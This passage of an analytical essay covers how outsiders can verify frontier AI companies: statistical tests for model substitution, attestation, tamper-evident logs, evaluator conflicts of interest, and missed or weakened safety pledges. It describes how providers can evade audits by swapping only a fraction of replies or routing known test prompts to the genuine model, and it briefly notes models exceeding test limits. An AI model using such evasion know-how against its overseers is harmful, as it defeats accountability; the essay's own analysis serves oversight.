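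To check whether a distance of 12 could be due to chance, the customer pools the answers, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance. The customer repeats this many times, and rejects the idea that the original sets came from the same distribution if fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a distance of 12 or more.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised and watermarked models. It detected a copy with only slightly reduced numerical precision much less often. When Gao and colleagues substituted an entirely different model, the test always detected the swap, except within the Llama family, where it detected some swaps only about three-quarters of the time.

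In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. A flag does not prove that a company swapped the model, because different settings or software can also change the answers. Liang co-founded Together AI, which was one of the nine providers tested and among those that passed every test. The paper discloses this connection, and its code is public.

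A dishonest provider can evade the test by substituting only some replies. If a fraction r of the replies comes from another model, the distance shrinks to r² of its full size, so swapping 20% of replies leaves 4% of the distance. Cai and colleagues found that at this rate the test caught a quantised model no more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. The provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

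Honest providers can fail these checks for harmless reasons. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose settings such as the randomness of answers, usually without documenting them. Another method, from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), flagged 78% of model swaps with 80 samples and only 8% of small changes in randomness. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model switched between low and high reasoning effort. Such a flag may be useful in a safety audit, since a model that reasons longer can have different abilities, but it is not evidence of a different model.

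Closed models are harder to check because customers have no reference copy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the official service as the reference and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave statistically different answers on two benchmarks. This method can expose a reseller but not OpenAI, whose own service is the reference. An evaluator with access before release could save the answers to its private test prompts as a reference, then send the same prompts to the live service from an ordinary account. A mismatch would justify asking the company what had changed.

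### What has reached frontier developers

In the table, "none known" means that there is no public evidence of such use.

| Technique | What it can show | Use with a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | A file has not changed since the audit | None known for a closed model's audit |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a processor runs | Google describes it for one of its services; Anthropic has published an early sketch |
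| Secure enclave | A test result, with model and questions kept secret | Trial with Anthropic staff in 2024; Google DeepMind's pilot in 2026 |
| Enclave linked to live replies | The audited model wrote this reply | None known; research prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model wrote this reply | None known; prototypes on open models |
| Statistical comparison | Two services answer differently | Mostly hosts of open models and resellers |

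The 2024 trial did not protect any secret model or data. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and a public biology dataset. According to noze, Google's system checks its machines against the company's internal reference values, so an outsider would need those values to repeat the check.

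### Records for what remains hidden

A company could pass all of these checks on its public service while running a second model elsewhere. Attestation covers only the machines that someone asks about, and a proof covers only the replies it accompanies. When staff use an unreleased model internally, there are no public answers to compare. A company could also change a model's behaviour through the system prompt without changing the weights, unless it has committed to the prompt as well.

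| Gap | Record that would narrow it | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| A second model behind one product name | Routing rules, and a count of requests sent to each hashed model | Traffic that bypasses the router |
| A changed system prompt or filter | A dated hash of every version, with the text open to the evaluator | Effects that nobody tested |
| Internal use | A list of all running copies, checked against total computing time | Use too small to show in the totals |

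Developers already publish part of this information. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact model name and settings used to produce its scores. A hash would make the record much stronger, because a company can serve a different model under the same name.

The evaluator also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the records. In a tamper-evident log, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

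hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If the company sends the latest hash to the evaluator every day, it cannot secretly change an old entry. Changing Monday's record would change every later hash, so Friday's hash would no longer match the one the evaluator holds.

This protects only what the company recorded. It would not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters, because the logging was off too. A separate count of requests as they entered the company's network could have exposed the fault by showing exchanges with no matching log entries.

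## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An evaluator compares a company's records with its claims. The company usually chooses the evaluator, decides what they may see and whether to invite them back, and sometimes pays them, which gives the evaluator a reason to please the company. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" before publishing an unfavourable report.

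### How findings bend without a lie

Suppose a company can choose among five honest evaluators, each with an independent 30% chance of judging a borderline safeguard adequate. If it hires one at random, it has a 30% chance of getting a favourable report. If it can learn their views beforehand, for instance from their earlier reports, the chance of finding at least one who favours the safeguard is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The company can then hire that evaluator and get a favourable report that is still honest. The gain is smaller if the evaluators tend to agree, but some remains as long as they sometimes differ.

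The company can also limit what the evaluator examines. When OpenAI asked METR to review its safety experiments on gpt-oss, METR (2025) called the scope "intentionally narrow" and reported that OpenAI had provided guidelines on which recommendations would qualify. OpenAI also had to approve the text. METR disclosed these limits and still made 17 recommendations, so the review had some value. But an evaluator can accurately answer the question it was given without examining a more worrying one.

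Evaluators also choose how to word their results. The same week of tests may support either "we found no evidence that the model can do this" or "we could not establish whether the model can do this." An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to prefer the first, which sounds more favorable to the developer.

Even after choosing a firm, the company may influence who does the work. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of its assessors' teams. It has good reason to vet people who will see unreleased models, but if it doesn't have to explain a refusal, it could also keep out a known critic. Readers can look for such conflicts only if they know who the evaluator was. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer preferred not to disclose which organisations had evaluated its model.

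### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how far such conflicts distort audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluters had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator.

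Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random for the new system and left the others under the old one. For the first group, they changed four rules:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not bargain over it or withhold it.
3. Independent technicians went back to a random selection of plants and repeated some of the auditor's readings.
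4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

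Plants under the new rules also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the differences between plants. The reduction came mainly from the heaviest polluters. Because the researchers changed the rules together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

### What carries over to AI

The most relevant evidence for AI is the behaviour of the auditors who worked under both systems, which suggests that an evaluator's reputation for honesty is a weaker safeguard than the terms on which it works. A fixed fee from a common fund would be as easy to arrange for AI companies as for factories. Repeat checks would also work for questions with a definite answer. A second evaluator could rerun some of the tests on the same checkpoint, or re-examine ten of the 30 records in a compliance review.

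Random assignment is harder because evaluators specialise. SecureBio's biologists would be a poor choice to attack a system that monitors AI agents, and within one specialty there may be only three or four candidates, so companies would often get the same evaluator again. If a company gets one of four evaluators at random each time, it has a 58% chance of getting its current evaluator again in at least one of its next three audits. With 40 evaluators, the chance would be 7%. Under random assignment, the company could not reward a lenient evaluator with the next audit, but it could still offer other work, free use of its models or a job.

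Paying evaluators for accuracy carries over least well to AI safety audits. A second technician can check a chimney's emissions reading by measuring again, but a second evaluator can't check a statement that catastrophic risk is "very low" in the same way. If an evaluator's pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, both would have a reason to write what they expected the other to write. A bonus for accuracy would make sense only for facts, such as whether a test took place.

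The plants also had a reason to respond, because their audit reports went to a regulator that could penalise them. AI companies mostly lack that reason, so independent evaluators might produce more honest reports about AI without making any model safer.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Investors relied on the top grade, AAA, as a sign that a security was very safe. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, explains that a bank unhappy with its grade could switch to a more compliant agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

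Government certification did not prevent this. As Scholl points out, an agency that refused to go along would have lost customers at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened its survival.

The rating agencies' methods also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, so even an agency with no conflict of interest would have got many ratings wrong. In AI evaluation, the methods are still immature and the companies choose the evaluators, so when an assessment turns out to be wrong, it may be hard to tell which problem caused the error.

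### Who pays the evaluators now

METR has gone furthest in refusing companies' money. It says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, model evaluations or reviews of companies' reports. Most of its funding comes from donations, with a small income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. In all of 2024, it received $13.6 million in contributions.

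METR accepts "significant free tokens" (free use of models) from developers for evaluations, research and engineering. This is a weaker tie than a fee because METR could buy the same service. But losing the tokens would be expensive, because METR now relies on AI agents to read material that is too much for its staff to read. Developers also give credits to smaller research groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists an Anthropic programme that typically offers $1,000 in credits, an amount unlikely to influence recipients.

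Donors can also influence evaluators. Some of METR's supporters give money to reduce catastrophic risks, so an alarming finding might help it raise more. But METR has repeatedly judged that particular models posed very low risks, which is evidence against a strong effect. A few funders also support several organisations in the field. Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, had also recommended a grant of about $2.2 million to Apollo Research.

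Apollo has since moved towards a commercial model. At the end of 2024, Apollo Research (2024) reported that its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising and still lacked the long-term donors they wanted. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It argued that as a nonprofit it would struggle to meet growing demand for its work.

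Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients to pay market rates. Apollo refuses payment that depends on its findings, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company must not take part in evaluating it. These rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee still has a reason to want the next contract.

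Apollo's new investors are also paying for a separate team that builds tools to monitor AI agents, initially for companies at the frontier of developing or using them. OpenAI is one such company, and Apollo is now assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect subversion. Apollo could lose a potential customer if its report is harsh, but finding that existing monitors are inadequate could help it sell its own. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. These directors may help, but publishing a list of the product team's customers would let readers judge the conflict themselves.

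Goodfire has an even closer commercial interest in OpenAI, the company it is working with. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with the company several times that summer. A Chinese account of this reporting, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, says a senior OpenAI manager proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another commercial arrangement. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. Turning down the offer shows some independence from OpenAI, but a company that wants developers as customers has a reason not to embarrass one. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has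 also owned a stake in Goodfire since investing $1 million in 2025.

In the table, "not stated" means that the accounts discussed here omit the detail.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Main source of money | Pay for the OpenAI work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | None; it accepts free tokens |
| Apollo Research | Fees, investors and some philanthropy | Not stated; its norm is a market-rate fee |
| Transluce | Not stated; it is a nonprofit | Not stated |
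| Goodfire | Investors and sales of its technology | Not stated |

OpenAI could fill the gaps by publishing the type and amount of each payment, which would reveal nothing about its models.

Anthropic has been more open about paying Accenture. It said publicly that it would fund the firm's evaluations directly because the work was urgent, and that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". The disclosure is welcome, but Accenture also earns money by promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses, so upsetting Anthropic could cost it far more than an evaluation contract. Other commercial evaluators are growing. Vals AI, which tests models on tasks from particular industries, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million.

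### A small pool of people

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in a technical report that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR competes directly with the AI companies for employees because it needs people who know how the companies train their models. An evaluator may therefore be examining a future employer or the work of a former colleague.

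Several people are known to have moved from developers to evaluators. Brundage left OpenAI and founded AVERI. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, now works at Goodfire, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks between OpenAI and Goodfire. People who have worked at a developer know where to look for problems, but they may also have friends there or own its shares.

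METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, while AVERI has accepted them. Brundage told Fortune, as quoted by The Decoder, that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right about their motives, but employees often own shares in their company, and a public campaign for stricter audits needs to be seen as free of that financial interest.

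Evaluators can also train newcomers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes hiring researchers from leading doctoral programmes and giving permanent jobs to some of its contractors. This enlarges the pool of evaluators without recruiting from the companies, though new staff need time to learn how a frontier developer works.

### The argument over licensed verifiers

Andrew Freedman's organisation, Fathom, wants governments to license private bodies called Independent Verification Organizations. As Scholl summarises the plan, a government would set safety outcomes, and these verifiers would check whether developers met them. Developers could choose to take part, and those that were certified would gain some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, provides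 for such bodies. Fathom helped draft its language, and OpenAI supports the provision.

Freedman mainly argues that evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue may start "rubber-stamping stuff" unless the government oversees them. He also wants to keep technical findings separate from political decisions about what to do with them. A lenient verifier would risk losing its licence, but only if officials noticed the leniency, and to do so they would need much of the expertise that the government hoped to get from the verifiers. Developers would still choose among the licensed bodies, as banks chose among certified rating agencies.

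Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a stronger version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, which could penalise them. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments cannot keep up with the technology and that private regulators competing for customers would invest in better methods.

Their plan depends on governments being able to measure whether a private regulator is achieving the required outcomes. This is reasonable for frequent harms, such as fraud committed with AI, but a regulator could do a poor job of preventing a rare catastrophe for years before anyone found out. The market would also have very few customers. If a private regulator earned a third of its income from one developer, it could hardly afford to penalise that developer.

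Scholl opposes the whole approach. He expects verifiers to offer the weakest checks the government allows, as quickly and cheaply as possible, because that is all their customers want. In many markets, buyers would object to weak checks. For example, people do not want a building that might burn down. But some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked product, because much of the harm would fall on others.

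He also doubts that punishment would keep verifiers honest. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. Customers did abandon Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The same problem would arise sooner in AI, because revoking one licence could remove much of the available expertise.

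Scholl's case is weakest on random assignment. He accepts that it was discussed as a remedy for the rating agencies, but argues that it would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. In Gujarat, auditors did not compete for plants under the new rules, yet their work improved because someone checked it and paid them for accuracy. Verifiers could also compete for a place on the list from which a regulator assigns them. Scholl's objection still has force where nobody can check accuracy, as with many of the most important questions about AI.

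Under Fathom's plan, licensing verifiers would achieve little on its own, because the developer could still choose the most lenient one. The plan's promised protection from lawsuits would make a lenient verifier more attractive. The plan would be much stronger if the government assigned the verifier and paid a second one to repeat part of the work.

### Remedies and what they would cost

| Remedy | What it would change | Cost in speed or expertise | Are there enough people? |
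|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Companies no longer pay their own evaluator | Little delay once companies agree on the fee | Yes; existing evaluators could do the work |
| Assignment by a regulator | Companies cannot shop for a lenient evaluator | Time for matching and security checks; a risk of a poor match | Few in each specialty |
| Rotation | Evaluators do not grow too close to one company | Each new team has to learn the company's systems | Not yet |
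| Ban on equity | Evaluators do not profit from the company's success | Former employees must sell their shares or stay away | Probably, from a smaller pool |
| Public auditors | Evaluators do not need companies as customers | Slower hiring, usually at lower pay | Only for selected models |
| Liability for negligent audits | Careless evaluators risk paying damages | Slower, more guarded reports; the price of insurance | Small nonprofits might withdraw |

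Money is not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their third level of assurance would cost several million dollars a year. If each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord paid $5 million a year into a common fund, the fund would receive $30 million a year, less than half of what donors pledged to METR in six months.

People are harder to find. Putting six evaluators at each of those companies, as Apollo did at OpenAI, would take 36 people. Rotation would eventually require a second team that already knew each company, bringing the total to 72, which is more than METR's whole staff. Keeping each team for two or three years and having one outsider repeat a sample of its work would take fewer people.

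Public auditors would still have a conflict of interest if their government wanted its own AI industry to succeed. They also need a right of access to models, as the UK institute found when Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. But they don't have to win business from the companies, so they are a good choice for repeating other evaluators' work.

Making evaluators liable for their reports could discourage careless approval, but it might also lead them to write conclusions too vague to be wrong. A fair rule would penalise skipped checks and undisclosed conflicts of interest rather than honest mistakes about a new technology. The tests can also cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. An evaluator would need insurance against such accidents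 as well as against claims over its reports.

Insurers could also choose the evaluator. The Decoder reports that Brundage expects them to demand audits before they cover AI companies or businesses that rely on AI. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to hire a strict evaluator. That reason is weaker for the largest disasters, because an insurer never pays more than the policy limit and may exclude such losses.

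Companies could start with a common fund and an independent board that assigned evaluators for fixed terms. A company could object to an evaluator, for example one that also worked for a rival, but would have to publish its reason. The fund could also buy model use at a published price, so that evaluators no longer relied on free tokens. Anthropic already says it prefers pooled funding in the long term, so it could promise its share now, on condition that a second developer joins.

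## Safety commitments that were missed, weakened or withdrawn

A promise to pay into such a fund would be voluntary, like most of the safety promises frontier developers have made since 2023. They have kept many of these promises, but they have missed some, kept others late and rewritten several. In a recent example, OpenAI's November agreements did not meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

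### Missed, then reinterpreted: OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received it. The team got far less, from a regular budget reassessed every quarter. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders reportedly turned down the team's requests for processors repeatedly. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned.

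The wording made the pledge hard to check. One person said OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. "Secured to date" also based the amount on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the promised 20% would shrink to 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four.

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI and Altman said the company was keeping the pledge, which they now described as covering company-wide safety work. Critics replied that the original announcement had introduced the team and the computing power together. The critics have the better argument, because the wider reading would let OpenAI count product filters it would need to build anyway, and outsiders could not tell how much research the pledge had supported.

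The four years end in July 2027, and there is still no public account of how much computing power OpenAI has allocated. In August 2026 the company said it was putting more computing power into understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring alone has a computing overhead of about 20%. That matches the percentage OpenAI pledged in 2023, but monitoring today's agents is different from the research it promised then.

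### Delivered late: Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul frameworks

Google was among the companies that promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published no safety report for weeks, and the first version, in April, had little detail, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Google explained that it regarded the March release as experimental, but the public was already using it. The report is now out. The promise's weak point is that it set no deadline, so it is easier to show that Google was slow than that it broke its word.

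The frameworks promised at Seoul were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. xAI published a draft as the summit opened and said a final version would follow within three months, but did not publish it until August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI still had no procedure linking a breached danger threshold to a release decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

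Z.ai, which signed at Seoul under its former name, Zhipu AI, had no published framework in July 2026, and the Index's reviewers were still asking Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral objects to the Index as a whole. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the Index's approach penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. This may justify a different kind of framework, but Mistral still needs one because it decides which models to release and cannot recall them afterwards.

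Anthropic has admitted to a smaller delay. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its own framework, and some of the tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders know about the lapse only because the company disclosed it. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. That reason is plausible, but the longer interval also makes another missed deadline less likely, whether or not the testing improves.

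### Changed without clear notice: Anthropic's next safety level

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In the 2023 version, Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the company would know the next danger threshold before its models approached it.

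In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, and Obsolete pointed out that the promised definition of ASL-4 was missing. Anthropic first replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests to show whether a model was nearing a threshold, and that the policy did not contain these.

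According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided to drop the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release. Anthropic said it preferred to reconsider the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade because dangerous capabilities do not naturally arrive in neat levels. The summary of that revision on Anthropic's website mentions the new commitment but not the one it replaced. Anthropic did disclose the change in a marked-up comparison linked from the same page, but few people would look there.

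Anthropic changed the policy again on 14 May, just over a week before the release. ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model's weights. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. The argument may be right, but outsiders had little time to examine it before the change took effect.

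The dispute over ASL-4 is now moot because the 2026 policy no longer lists safeguards for future levels. Anthropic came to consider such lists "overly rigid", and the policy instead describes the arguments for safety that a developer should be able to make.

### Replaced openly: Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The original text, quoted by PC Gamer, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

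Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither condition holds if several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless, so Anthropic has no obligation to wait in the situation where a race would be most dangerous.

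Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also says that tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, that governments have acted slowly, and that some of the strongest safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. It cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company more bluntly cited "heightened competition".

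Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some conclude no developer's safety promises are worth anything. The Index's reviewers similarly found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

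Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is a serious one, since a company that stops loses some of its influence over the others and the gain in safety may be small. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It says it recognised then that the hardest safeguards would probably need governments' help, and hoped the help would arrive in time. It could therefore have foreseen the risk that the help would not arrive, and it made the promise anyway. It also conceded in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

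Anthropic has since slowed down without being required to. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and that no incident or credible concern prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, which is some evidence that caution need not deter investors.

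Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only Anthropic can know whether its beliefs have changed, whereas under the old promise an outsider could at least have compared a model's abilities with the safeguards in place. Losing six weeks matters in this industry, but the policy would not oblige Anthropic to do so again.

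### An exception in advance: OpenAI and its rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says that before doing so it would confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

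The reasoning resembles Anthropic's. If a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere, one company's restrictions prevent less harm. The conditions are also better than an unconditional right to change course, because the public would at least learn that OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable and whether its own adjustment added to the risk. If several developers adopt such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards in turn.

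OpenAI is not known to have used the exception. The framework containing it has been under revision since OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Scoring companies against their promises

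These cases are a selection of failures, so they cannot show how often companies keep their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for all 16 companies that had joined the 2023 commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses external red-teaming or limits access to its model weights. They searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator for which they found enough evidence.

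Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%) and settled the rest with the whole team. Wang and colleagues blame many of the disagreements on vague promises, such as one to "empower" trust and safety teams.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the commitment, and only the same two showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

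Security of model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but its other figures show that 17% is correct. The 16 companies were each scored on three indicators, for a possible total of 48 points. Eleven companies got no points, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two each, and the remaining two companies can have had only one each. That makes eight points, or 17% of the total, while an average of 22.9% would require 11.

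A low score does not prove that a company broke a promise. Wang and colleagues gave a zero both when a company's documents fell short and when they found no documents. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so each score is a minimum if the companies' documents are accurate. OpenAI satisfied at least 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which joined only five months before the cut-off date, satisfied at least four. It may have met others without saying so, though not those that call for public reports.

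Some scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that make neither got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected.

Wang and colleagues defend giving a zero when a company has disclosed nothing, arguing that the promises were public and each company decides what to disclose. That is fair if the aim is to measure accountability, but many readers will take the scores as a measure of conduct. A scorecard with three marks, "shown", "contradicted" and "unknown", would avoid the confusion. OpenAI's 20% pledge would probably count as "contradicted", while many of the zeros for securing model weights would become "unknown". Wang and colleagues propose that companies report what they have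 done about each commitment, for example six months after making it.

The AI Safety Index is broader and relies more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. In the table, a dash means the study did not cover the company.

| Company | White House indicators shown by end of 2024 | Index grade, July 2026 (top score 4.3) | Answered the Index survey |
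|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | – | – |
| Amazon | 66.7% | – | – |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Apple | 13.3% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | – | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | No |

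The Index grades companies against the reviewers' idea of good practice, including on military use, which many of the promises did not cover, so a company could keep every promise and still get a D. Axios notes that the institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' standards may therefore be stricter than those of most experts, though this affects the companies' grades more than their ranking.

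The four companies that did not answer the survey have the four lowest scores. They may be less safe, or the reviewers may have had less evidence to give them credit for. But answering the survey was not enough to earn a good grade, since Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

### Why frameworks have to change

Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and there are good reasons to revise a safety framework. Companies have to write rules for abilities that no model has yet. A test that was difficult in 2024 may be trivial two years later, as most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were for Opus 4.6, and a company that kept using it would be following a useless rule. Some revisions also make a framework stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve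 the choice of reviewer.

The defence is strongest when a company has learned something about the danger or about how well a safeguard works, and weaker when the main change is the cost of keeping the promise. A promise to pause is valuable because pausing is expensive. If the company can withdraw the promise once that expense becomes clear, it gives the public little protection.

Obsolete draws a similar line between clarifying details and going back on a commitment, but doesn't say how to tell them apart. A practical test could begin by asking whether the new text allows anything that the old one forbade. If it does, five further questions help to distinguish a revision from a retreat:

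1. Did the company announce the change in advance, leaving outsiders time to object? Thirty days would be enough for most changes.
2. Did it publish a comparison of the two versions that lists every promise it removed?
3. Did it give reasons, and do they concern new evidence about risks and safeguards?
4. Did someone outside the company review the change before it took effect, with freedom to publish their opinion?
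5. Was a model about to trigger the old rule?

The last question deserves the most weight, because a company has the strongest motive to find reasons for loosening a rule just before the rule applies. The company could avoid much of the suspicion by keeping the old rule in force for any model already in training. Urgent changes that only make a framework stricter should be allowed to take effect immediately.

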